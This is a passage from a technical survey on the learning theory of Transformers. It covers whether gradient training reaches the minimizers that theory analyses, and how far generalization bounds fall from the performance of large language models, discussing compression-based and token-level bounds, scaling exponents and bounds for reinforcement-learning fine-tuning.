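### A few long strings against many short ones

To test the predictions, Henry and colleagues trained ordinary 32-bit Transformers with Adam on three families of tasks. The models had to detect whether at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's had occurred, detect whether all k letters of an alphabet had occurred, or list which letters had followed the current letter earlier in the string. They tested the trade-off on strings five times as long as the training strings, with ten random seeds per setting.

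Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, and for a fixed total number of letters, a few long strings could work better than many short ones. The alphabet task with 15 letters shows why. If all letters are equally likely, a random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a string of 50 letters does so 60% of the time. A learner trained only on short strings therefore gets almost no positive examples.

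Harder tasks required more training strings and longer ones, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained model had little effect, although even the Guess and Check bound grows with it. This is evidence against using the empirical risk minimizer's B, which grows with the full parameter count, to describe what training requires.

The experimental setup favours the theory. Henry and colleagues kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, fixed-precision Transformers can represent all three tasks, and the tasks were designed so that the decisive events are rare in short strings. The results support the shape of the trade-off on such tasks, but they don't test the threshold formula, whose values far exceed the length of any string one could train on.

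## Whether gradient training reaches the predictor the bounds describe

Most of the bounds so far apply to an exact empirical risk minimizer, which nobody knows how to compute for a Transformer of realistic size. In practice, people train from random weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower the training loss. Kim and colleagues say they don't study whether training reaches their minimizer, and most of the other papers don't address the question either.

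### Why training can miss the minimum

If the training loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the minimum. A Transformer's loss isn't convex, partly because attention scores multiply query weights by key weights. If both weight matrices start at zero, the scores and both matrices' gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes either matrix.

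Softmax causes a second problem. With two tokens and equal scores, a small increase in one score raises its attention weight by a quarter as much. If the right token's score is 10 below the other's, the same increase has about 5,500 times less effect, so training gets almost no signal that this token matters. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) also cites a proof that softmax can create local minima, where training gets stuck above the lowest loss.

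Some theorems, such as those of Gurevych and colleagues, make the search even harder by limiting the number of nonzero weights. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10 of 100 weights are nonzero, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't search through them.

### Optimization error in the oracle inequality

Imperfect training enters the oracle inequality for squared loss through Δ, the expected excess of the final training loss over the minimum. In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber proves that this term is unavoidable. For sparse feed-forward networks and any ε between 0 and 1,

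$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta-v\;\le\;\mathbb E[\text{excess risk}]\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)^2(a+\Delta)+v .$$

Here a is the squared approximation error, and v is the estimation term, roughly the number of nonzero weights divided by N, times a constant that depends on ε. If ε = 0.1, v = 0.01 and training misses the minimum by Δ = 0.05, the expected excess risk is at least 0.03, however small a is.

The lower bound also limits the gain from stopping early, because when v is small, Δ can't be much larger than v without increasing the prediction error. If the class is so large that v exceeds 1, the inequality puts no useful limit on Δ. The proof covers feed-forward networks, but a similar inequality should hold for any Transformer class with a small enough covering number.

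The size of Δ for gradient descent is still unknown. Schmidt-Hieber mentions a heuristic from physics that the losses of all local minima lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. If proven, the width of this band would bound Δ for every method that reaches a local minimum.

### A Transformer classifier trained by gradient descent

Kohler and Krzyżak include the training itself in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier*, a 2023 preprint that they revised in 2024. Their classifier runs m hard-attention Transformers f₁, …, f_m side by side and predicts the sign of

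$$w_1f_1(x)+\dots+w_mf_m(x),\qquad w_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j w_j\le1 .$$

The weights inside the Transformers start at random values from a wide range, and a random pruning step sets many of them to zero. The outer weights w_j start at zero. Gradient descent then lowers the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))) for labels y of ±1. After every step, the method brings the outer weights back within their limits and keeps the inner weights within a fixed distance of their starting values.

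The probability of label 1 follows the hierarchical composition model of Gurevych and colleagues, with components of smoothness s ≥ 1 in K variables. For large enough N, the excess misclassification rate over the best classifier of all is at most

$$c\,(\ln N)^3\max_{(s,K)}N^{-\min\{s/(4s+2K),\;1/6\}} .$$

For s = 1 and K = 2, the exponent is 1/8, half of what Gurevych and colleagues get for the exact minimizer. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as much data, instead of 16 times. If the label is almost certain for nearly all inputs, the exponent rises to 1/4.

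The theorem works because one of the random Transformers is bound to be good if there are enough of them. If one in a million is good, three million draws contain at least one with 95% probability. Gradient descent then only has to shift the outer weights toward the good ones, which is a convex problem. The extra Transformers don't add to the estimation error, because a weighted average of functions from a class can't fit random signs better than the best function in the class. With at least q good Transformers and t steps, the optimization error is of order

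$$\frac{\Lambda+1}{\sqrt q}+\frac{B^2}{t},$$

where Λ limits how fast a good Transformer's output changes with its inner weights, and B limits the gradient for the outer weights.

The number of Transformers must grow faster than exp((ln N)³√N), which is about 10⁴²⁴ at N = 100. The proof also works if training never changes the inner weights. Kohler and Krzyżak describe this as "representation guessing and not representation learning". The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can reach a good rate in principle, but not how it finds useful attention patterns in a network small enough to run on a computer.

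### Linear attention on linear regression

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, study a case simple enough to follow from the first training step to the final error. Each prompt has its own weight vector β, whose coordinates are Gaussian with variance ψ². The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix H, and the labels are β·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The model is the linear attention layer that Kim and colleagues use, applied directly to the inputs instead of to learned features. With some weights fixed at zero and the remaining matrices merged into one matrix G, its prediction for the query x is

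$$f=x^{\top}G\,u,\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i .$$

Training starts at G = 0 and uses each of the Γ tasks once. If y is the query's label and γ the step size, which shrinks during training, each task changes G by

$$G\;\leftarrow\;G-\gamma\,(f-y)\,x\,u^{\top}.$$

In one dimension, G is a single number g. Suppose a prompt has inputs 1, −1 and 2 with labels 2, −1 and 3, so u = 3. The query x = 1 has label 2. With g = 0, the prediction is 0. One gradient step with step size 0.05 raises g to 0.3 and the prediction to 0.9.

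If H, ψ² and σ² are all 1, the expected loss is lowest when g equals the average of uβ divided by the average of u². The first average is 1 and the second is (n + 3)/n, so the best g is n/(n + 3), or 0.5 for three examples. In general, the best matrix is

$$G^*=\Big(\frac{n+1}{n}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{n}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The trained layer performs one step of gradient descent on the prompt, starting from slope 0. The gradient of half the prompt's mean squared error there is −u, so a step of size g gives the slope gu, which is 1.5 in the example. In higher dimensions, G is a matrix of step sizes.

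The best possible predictor here is ridge regression, which divides the sum of x_iy_i by 1 plus the sum of x_i². In the example, this gives 9/7, or 1.29. The layer divides by n + 3 instead, whatever the inputs in the prompt. With three examples, its average squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.34 for ridge regression. With a hundred examples, its error is 0.029, compared with 0.010.

Wu and colleagues describe the trained layer as nearly optimal, but their theorem holds only up to a constant factor and assumes that the noise is not small compared with the signal. For H = I and long prompts, the layer's error is about 1 + (d + 1)ψ²/σ² times that of ridge regression. With d = 1 and ψ² = 1, this factor is 3 when σ² = 1 and 201 when σ² = 0.01.

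Training also tunes the layer to one prompt length. If the input variances fall like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a layer trained on prompts of 10,000 examples and tested on prompts of 100 has an error of order 1, while ridge regression has an error of order 0.1.

### How many tasks the linear layer needs

With G = 0 at the start, Wu and colleagues bound the expected excess risk over the best matrix by two terms. One is the error that gradient descent would still have with unlimited tasks, and it shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The other is of order

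$$(\psi^2\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}\ln\Gamma}{\Gamma} .$$

The effective dimension D_eff counts only those entries of G that training moves appreciably. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it is d², the full number of parameters. But if some directions hardly vary, their entries stay near zero and add little error. With variances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the largest allowed initial step size, the whole bound is of order

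$$\frac{\big(n^2+(\ln\Gamma)^2\big)\ln\Gamma}{\Gamma},$$

whatever d is. For n = 10 and Γ = 100,000 this is 0.027 without its constant. For d = 1,000, G has a million entries, so infinitely many matrices fit all 100,000 training labels exactly, and some of them predict terribly on new prompts. A bound that covers every empirical risk minimizer has to allow for those. Gradient descent from zero avoids them here, and the proof takes advantage of this.

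Wu and colleagues merge the weights into one matrix, which makes the loss convex, and leave training with the original parameters for future work. Kim and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that gradient descent reaches the global minimum for one linear attention layer, but that proof assumes an unlimited number of training tasks.

### Finding a subspace shared by all tasks

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, show that a model can also learn through training which input directions matter. Their tasks have the form g(β·x), where β comes from a k-dimensional subspace that all tasks share and g is a polynomial of degree P that differs between tasks. The inputs are Gaussian, and the model has a layer of m ReLU units followed by one layer of linear attention.

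The training has two stages. The first takes a single large gradient step on the ReLU units' input weights, starting from random directions and a small diagonal attention matrix with random signs. Averaged over tasks, this step moves each unit's weight vector along its component in the shared subspace, while weight decay cancels the old weights. If only the first two of three coordinates matter, a unit that starts at (0.6, 0, 0.8) ends up pointing roughly along (1, 0, 0). The second stage draws new tasks and new random biases for the units, then finds the best attention matrix exactly by solving a convex problem with a penalty on large entries.

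The mean absolute error on new tasks then exceeds the noise level by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^{3P}}{m}+k^{4P}\Big(\frac1{\Gamma_2}+\frac1{n_2}+\frac1n\Big)},$$

up to logarithms, where Γ₂ and n₂ are the number of tasks and the prompt length in the second stage and n is the prompt length in the test. The input dimension d doesn't appear, although any method that sees only the test prompt needs at least order d examples. The cost of finding the subspace falls on the first stage. If Q is the lowest degree in the tasks' expansion in Hermite polynomials, that stage needs order d^(Q+1)k^Q tasks and d^(2Q+1)k examples in total. For d = 100 and k = Q = 2, this is four million tasks with 5,000 examples each.

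To test this outside the simplified setting, Oko and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 22.3 million parameters in the usual way, for 100,000 steps, on tasks with P = 4. With k = 8, its error for a given prompt length was nearly the same for d = 16, 32 and 64. With d fixed, it needed longer prompts as k increased from 2 to 8. These results support the claim that ordinary training finds the shared subspace, but not the factor k^(4P), which is 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for k = 8.

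### Softmax attention and more than one layer

Arda and colleagues keep the softmax. Their model has one layer with m heads, each followed by a single smooth unit, and it makes its prediction from a fixed query. The heads start in random pairs that cancel, so the first output is exactly zero. After t steps of gradient descent, the training loss of the averaged weights is at most of order

$$\frac{d_*^2}{\sqrt t}+\sqrt{\frac{d_*\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_*^3}{m}},\qquad d_*=d+\ln\frac{m}{\delta},$$

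with high probability over the random start. Input length does not appear, because the gradient for a head's query-key matrix depends on how much the tokens vary under its attention weights. That variation is at most 1 for tokens of length at most 1.

With d = 8, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, reducing the last term to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million heads, and reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 40 million steps. The theorem covers only the training loss. Arda and colleagues cite work by Deora and colleagues that bounds both the training loss and the generalization gap for a one-layer classifier, under conditions on the data and the starting weights.

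In the proof, every head also stays close to its starting point. In one experiment with 256 heads, each 8 × 8 query-key matrix started with a Frobenius norm of about 8 and could move by at most 0.19. The attention patterns therefore stay almost random, and the labels must come from a function that such a nearly fixed network can represent.

Other proofs for softmax avoid this restriction by choosing special tasks. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) shows that, with Gaussian inputs, one layer recovers the value matrix and attention weights of the teacher network that produced the labels. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a layer trained to imitate gradient descent learns a normalized version of it. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) proves fast convergence after changing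 the algorithm and adding a penalty to the loss.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) instead transfers results from linear attention. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and example i has the score q·x_i, the softmax average of the labels β·x_i tends to β·q as the prompt grows, which is linear in q. Convergence can be slow because the softmax weights concentrate on a few examples, which reduces the effective number of examples from n to about n·exp(−‖q‖²). When ‖q‖² = 10, this is about n/22,000. A layer can avoid much of this reduction by using smaller scores and larger output weights.

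Proofs for more than one layer simplify the network or the training. Arda and colleagues cite a result by Nichani and colleagues for two attention layers without feed-forward layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) trains a model in two stages, and the model also solves longer tasks than those it was trained on.

| | Network | Starting weights | What training changes | Error bounded |
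|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and Krzyżak | average of many hard-attention Transformers | random, with random pruning | outer weights, and inner weights slightly | excess misclassification over the best of all |
| Wu and colleagues | one linear attention layer | zero | one merged matrix | excess risk over the best matrix |
| Oko and colleagues | ReLU layer, then linear attention | random units, small diagonal attention matrix | ReLU layer in one step, then attention exactly | absolute error on new tasks |
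| Arda and colleagues | one softmax layer with many heads | random pairs that cancel | all weights, but only slightly | training loss |

### Too pessimistic or too optimistic?

Training can favour simple solutions, but it doesn't do so reliably. Many researchers think this preference makes bounds for every minimizer too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues' effective dimension is a proven example of the preference, and Henry and colleagues' Guess and Check learner has it built into its definition. However, Kohler and Krzyżak cite their own earlier proof that over-parametrized networks can reach the global minimum by gradient descent and still predict badly on new data. Similarly, the Transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on running sums did not learn a simple solution that works for all lengths.

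A bound for the empirical risk minimizer doesn't require training to find the network constructed in the existence proof. Training almost certainly won't find the one constructed by Shi and colleagues, which stores a huge table of function values. The construction only proves that the lowest loss in the class is small, and any other network in the class with a similarly low training loss gets nearly the same guarantee. With exact labels, the minimum can't be below zero, so the measured training loss is an upper limit on how far training fell short of the minimum. If that loss is 0.003, imperfect training adds only a small multiple of 0.003 to the bound. With noisy labels, bounding this gap also requires an estimate of the noise.

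The size of the class determines which objection matters more. When the class is small compared with N, all its networks with a low training loss predict about equally well, and the open question is whether training can reach such a loss. A class large enough to fit arbitrary labels also contains networks that fit the training data but fail on new data, so a proof for such a class has to analyze the training algorithm. The four results in the table do this by making the problem convex in at least one stage or nearly linear in the weights.

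## How far the bounds are from the performance of large models

A language model with 125 million parameters is small by current standards, but parameter-counting bounds already say nothing useful about it. Havrilla and Liao trained one with 12 layers and a context of 1,024 tokens on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. Leaving out the unspecified constants, the VC bound of Yang and colleagues gives

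$$LW\log_2(TW)=12\times125{,}000{,}000\times36.9\approx5.5\times10^{10}.$$

The text fills only 8.8 million sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 6,300 times fewer than the bound requires. Counting every token as an independent example would still give only 9 billion examples. The calculation also assumes hard attention and a yes-or-no output, which keeps the bound smaller. The known bound for softmax attention is far larger.

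Bigger models don't do better. In the Chinchilla scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. That makes N = 20W/T sequences, so the VC bound exceeds the number of sequences by a factor of

$$\frac{LW\log_2(TW)}{20W/T}=\frac{LT\log_2(TW)}{20}.$$

The number of parameters almost cancels out. The factor is about 23,000 for the small model's architecture and about 293,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a context of 4,096 tokens.

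If we instead count bits, at 16 per weight, the small model's generalization gap is at most 8.9. All these bounds are vacuous, yet models of this size predict new text far better than chance.

### The case against uniform bounds

The bounds above are *uniform*, meaning that they hold for every function in the class at once. Many researchers think that no uniform bound can explain why large networks work. Their argument starts from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), the experiment showed that practical networks can easily fit random data. When each label is chosen at random from two equally likely options, such a network has a training error of 0 and an error of 50% on new examples.

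This premise may not hold for language models. A compute-optimal model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry 312 bits, or 15.6 bits each. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put the capacity of language models at about 4 bits per parameter, so a compute-optimal model could memorize only about 1% of a random text as long as its training data. The premise is more plausible for one random label per document, because large models have far more parameters than training documents.

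A class this flexible also contains functions that fit the real training data and fail on new data. Training on the real examples together with many more wrongly labelled ones would find such a function. A uniform bound must hold for this function too, so the bound must be large.

Ordinary training doesn't select for functions that generalize badly, so a bound could cover only the functions that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even such a bound can be too loose to explain low test error. In their examples, gradient descent produces classifiers with a test error below some small ε, but a two-sided uniform bound over just those classifiers is larger than 1 − ε.

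A linear classifier trained on 100 examples with labels of ±1 shows how this can happen. Each input has one informative number, equal to 0.1 times the label, and 10,000 noise numbers, each randomly 0.0141 or −0.0141. The learner multiplies each input by its label and uses the sum of the results as its weights, which amounts to one gradient step from zero. On a new input, the informative number contributes 1 toward the correct label and the noise typically contributes 0.2 in a random direction, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

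Flipping the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a dataset that was just as likely to occur as the original. But the classifier learned from the original gets every flipped example wrong, because each example's own noise now contributes −2. A bound that holds for typical datasets and for every classifier that training can produce must therefore allow a difference of almost 1 between risk and training error.

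This example doesn't affect one-sided bounds, which only have to rule out a risk well above the training error, because the classifier does worse on the flipped data than on new data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. The result also doesn't contradict VC theory. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains, a uniform bound can be necessary for learning a class in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Nor does the result affect the regression rates of Lai and Sun, because their classes are small compared with N.

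### A bound for one trained model

Another way out is to give different functions different bounds. Before seeing the data, fix a code that assigns every possible model a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If C is the length of a model's string, the sum of 2^(−C) over all models is at most 1. The union bound can then give each model a share δ2^(−C) of the allowed failure probability, instead of equal shares. For losses in an interval of width G, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

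$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;G\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

for every model f. The number of bits in the trained model, times ln 2, has replaced ln|H|. A billion-parameter model that compresses to 1,000 bits gets the same bound of 0.059 at N = 100,000 as the class of 2^1000 functions did.

The formula also handles random labels. Memorizing N random binary labels takes about N bits, which gives a bound of 0.59, just above the true gap of 0.5. A model that learned a short rule has a much smaller bound, even if the same network could have memorized noise. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to models drawn at random, replacing C ln 2 with a divergence between two distributions over models.

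The bound applies to the model that the bits describe, so if compression changes the predictions, the guarantee covers the compressed model and not the original.

### Documents as samples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first such bounds for language models. They treated whole documents as the independent examples because tokens depend on one another. The loss is cross-entropy in bits, averaged over each document's tokens.

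They kept this loss bounded by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. If the uniform part has weight α, every token has probability at least α/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). For V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, this limit is 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits.

Compression is the harder problem, because with 8.8 million samples, bounding the error-rate gap by 0.5 requires the model to fit in 6.3 million bits, or one bit for every 20 weights of the small model. Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters in a restricted form called SubLoRA. The weights start at random values, and training can change some of the matrices only by adding low-rank matrices, whose entries must lie in a random low-dimensional subspace. A short seed reproduces the random parts, so the code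 stores only the coordinates in the subspace, rounded to a few levels.

| Training | Bound (bits per token) | Measured on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

For the SubLoRA model, the bound is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss, but that loss is 6.2 bits worse than with ordinary training. Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The bound on its next-token error rate is 96.4%, barely better than guessing.

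They also conclude that larger models get better bounds, but the evidence is thin. For models with 124 to 849 million parameters, the bounds range between 11.95 and 12.12 bits with no steady trend, although they tuned the settings thoroughly only for the smallest model.

### Tokens as samples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. The difference between a token's expected loss and its actual loss averages zero, given everything before that token. Azuma's inequality limits the average of such differences much as Hoeffding's does for independent losses, so the number of tokens takes the place of N. With 9 billion tokens, an error-rate gap of 0.5 allows 52 bits per weight for the small model, more than the 16 it normally uses.

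However, the theorem now bounds a different quantity, the expected loss on the contexts in the training text when only the next token in each is redrawn. It does not measure loss on new contexts. If every context determined its next token, redrawing would change nothing, and a model that had memorized the text would have a gap of zero.

Lotfi and colleagues answer that many tokens could plausibly follow most contexts, so memorizing the one that appeared isn't enough. They estimated the new quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But these models differ mainly in size, so almost any quantity that improves with size would correlate strongly with that accuracy.

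Pretrained models now get non-vacuous bounds without special training; their weights only need to be rounded. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound is 7.61 bits. The next table gives the bounds for LLaMA2 models at two bits per weight, evaluated on 1.2 trillion tokens of text. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on error rate | Part due to model size | Implied measured error |
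|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6 points | 41% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | 9 points | 39% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20 points | 38% |

The largest model predicts best but has the worst guarantee, because at a fixed number of bits per weight, the bound's penalty grows like the square root of the model's size and outweighs the improvement in fit.

In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models that could see only the last few tokens. The bound was 13.9 bits with no context, 9.0 with two tokens, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. Simple tables of word-sequence frequencies never got below 10.5, so the bounds reflect something the tables don't capture. Still, nearly all of the guaranteed improvement from context comes from the last four tokens.

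### Bounds that improve with scale

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token bound by taking the variance of the loss into account. Let c be the compressed size per training token, C ln 2/(NT). Measuring loss in nats (natural logarithms instead of base 2), they bound the gap by about

$$c\ln V+(\sigma_\ell+\sqrt2)\sqrt c+\text{loss from rounding the weights},$$

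where σ_ℓ measures how much the loss varies around the value the model itself expects. The largest term is now proportional to c instead of √c, which helps because c is well below 1.

For a typical compute-optimal model with three bits per weight, c is about 0.1, and Finzi and colleagues estimate a gap of at most 1.8 nats. The leading term of the older inequality would alone be at least 2.5 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the new bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives the correct token is then about 14% in training and guaranteed to be at least about 2%. The bound is far from vacuous, but the actual gap after a single pass through the data is extremely small, so nearly all of the 1.8 nats is slack.

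They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because rounding its weights failed. The bound fell as the models grew. However, at four bits per weight, the two largest terms in the guaranteed gap, about 1.5 and 0.5 nats, don't depend on scale. The gap shrinks only through the variance and rounding terms, which total a fraction of a nat, and the rest of the bound's improvement comes from lower training loss.

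For the gap to keep shrinking, the number of bits per weight has to fall. The newest method achieves this by encoding the training process instead of the weights. Qiu and colleagues use a teacher model, trained on real text, and a student that learns only from text it generates itself:

1. The student generates candidate batches of text from a random seed that the decoder also has.
2. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, in such a way that the accepted batch is distributed like the teacher's own text.
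3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate, and the student trains on that batch.

The decoder repeats these steps without the teacher and ends up with the same student. Each number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, plus a small overhead per batch. If the teacher gives one of two tokens a probability of 3/4 and the student gives each 1/2, the divergence is 0.19 bits, whereas storing the token takes 1 bit. When the two models agree, the code takes almost no bits, however many weights they have.

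For compute-optimal models, the code takes close to one bit per parameter, and this number falls as a power of model size. At exactly one bit, Finzi and colleagues' formula gives a gap of about 0.7 nats instead of 1.8. The resulting guarantees are tighter than those for four-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed to do no harm, and they tighten further as models grow. If the power law continues, the guaranteed gap tends to zero. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens many times, the training loss kept falling but the bound was best after about one pass, which fits the usual pattern of overfitting.

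The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, and is still restricted to training contexts. Nobody could write the code for a large model, because the number of tries needed to find the right candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. But the theorem requires only the code's length, which one can calculate from an ordinary training run at 2.33 times the usual computation.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a guarantee for networks that haven't been compressed or otherwise modified. The guarantee can't be right as stated. For one way of dividing up the inputs, their bound adds the same 36.65 percentage points to the training error of all 30 image classifiers they test, because the added term doesn't depend on the model. A lookup table that stores the label of every training image has no training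 error, so the bound on its error would be 36.65%, but it would be wrong on almost every new image.

A test set is much better than any of these bounds for estimating how good a model is. With 10,000 independent held-out examples, the risk exceeds the measured error rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The compression bounds are interesting because they connect good performance to how little information the model had to take from its data.

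### Predicted and measured scaling exponents

A theory can predict how fast the loss falls even if its constants are wrong. Havrilla and Liao tested this for their rate N^(−2s/(2s+D₀)), where D₀ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. They represented each token by the last-layer output of a trained model and estimated D₀ from the distances between neighbouring points. A typical estimate was 15.6, which for s = 1 predicts an exponent of 2/17.6 = 0.114. On web text, SQL code and simple children's stories, the measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and each was within 0.02 of its prediction.

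This test is weak. An error of 0.02 either way allows any dimension from 13 to 19. The estimate of D₀ also depends on the model that produces the representations, and rose from 15.6 to 20.0 on one dataset as that model grew. The value s = 1 is an assumption.

A more serious problem is that the exponents describe different quantities. The theorem bounds the excess risk, which can fall to zero, while Havrilla and Liao fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the total loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so the total loss has a floor. Suppose the floor is 2 nats and the excess falls from 1 to 0.5. The total then falls only from 3 to 2.5, so an exponent of 0.28 for the excess looks like 0.07 for the total.

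The Chinchilla law subtracts the floor:

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{W^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(NT)^{\beta}} .$$

Chinchilla's published data exponent β is 0.28, and a later refit used by Finzi and colleagues gives 0.37. With s = 1, text would need an intrinsic dimension of 5.1 or 3.4 to match these values, and 19 to match the exponent of 0.095 published for GPT-2. The exponents for model size are also inconclusive. The theory predicts 2/D₀, or 0.13 for a dimension of 15.6, but the published values are 0.076 for GPT-2 and 0.34 for Chinchilla.

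Finzi and colleagues tested a different prediction in 2025. The area between the loss curve and its final value is a rough estimate of the information the model has absorbed. If the loss follows the Chinchilla law, this area should grow like (NT)^(1−β), with an exponent of 0.63. For the Pythia models, they measured an exponent of 0.5 ± 0.1. Both exponents come from loss curves, so the comparison is a consistency check, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the curves have this shape.

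One can also get a power law from the statistics of text, without any geometry. Suppose a text draws on a long list of separate facts, and the k-th most common one occurs with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After N examples, a learner has typically seen the facts up to about k = N^(1/(1+a)). The rest have a total probability of order

$$N^{-a/(1+a)},$$

so the error falls at this rate if the learner knows exactly the facts it has seen. An exponent of 0.28 requires a = 0.39. Without an independent measurement of a, such a model can fit any exponent below 1, which is much the same weakness as an uncertain dimension. Matching a single exponent therefore can't tell us which explanation is right.

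### Shifted data, reinforcement learning and new problems

All of these guarantees apply to the average error over the distribution that produced the data. A model with a 5% error rate could be wrong on every input of a kind that makes up 5% of the examples, and if users then ask only about that kind, its error rate is 100%. Henry and colleagues' result on longer inputs avoids this limitation only by restricting both the model and the target. The token bounds don't cover text the model generates, because the contexts it creates as it writes differ from the training contexts.

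After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. A bound for the pretrained model doesn't carry over to the changed model. But Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the result of this later stage separately. The pretrained model is fixed before the new prompts are drawn, so only the change to its weights has to be encoded. They handle the randomness of the model's answers by treating the random numbers behind each answer as part of the input.

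The method trains a teacher by reinforcement learning, then trains a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounds those numbers. The students kept 84–97% of the accuracy of standard fine-tuning, with updates that were on average 14,796 times as compressible. With a 100-bit update, 10,000 prompts and many sampled answers per prompt, the gap would be only about 6.4 points. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the pretrained model and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

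These guarantees are the closest here to measured performance, but they apply to heavily compressed updates and to new prompts from the same distribution. For a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from it, and the bound then amounts to a test on those examples. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The open mathematical problems that AI models solved in 2026 are even further from what these theorems cover. People pick such problems because earlier attempts failed, so the problems are not random draws from any training distribution. We can also infer little about one particular problem from a bound on average error. A model that fails on 90% of open problems has a high error rate but still solves the other 10%, and a computer can check each proof regardless of where the problem came from.
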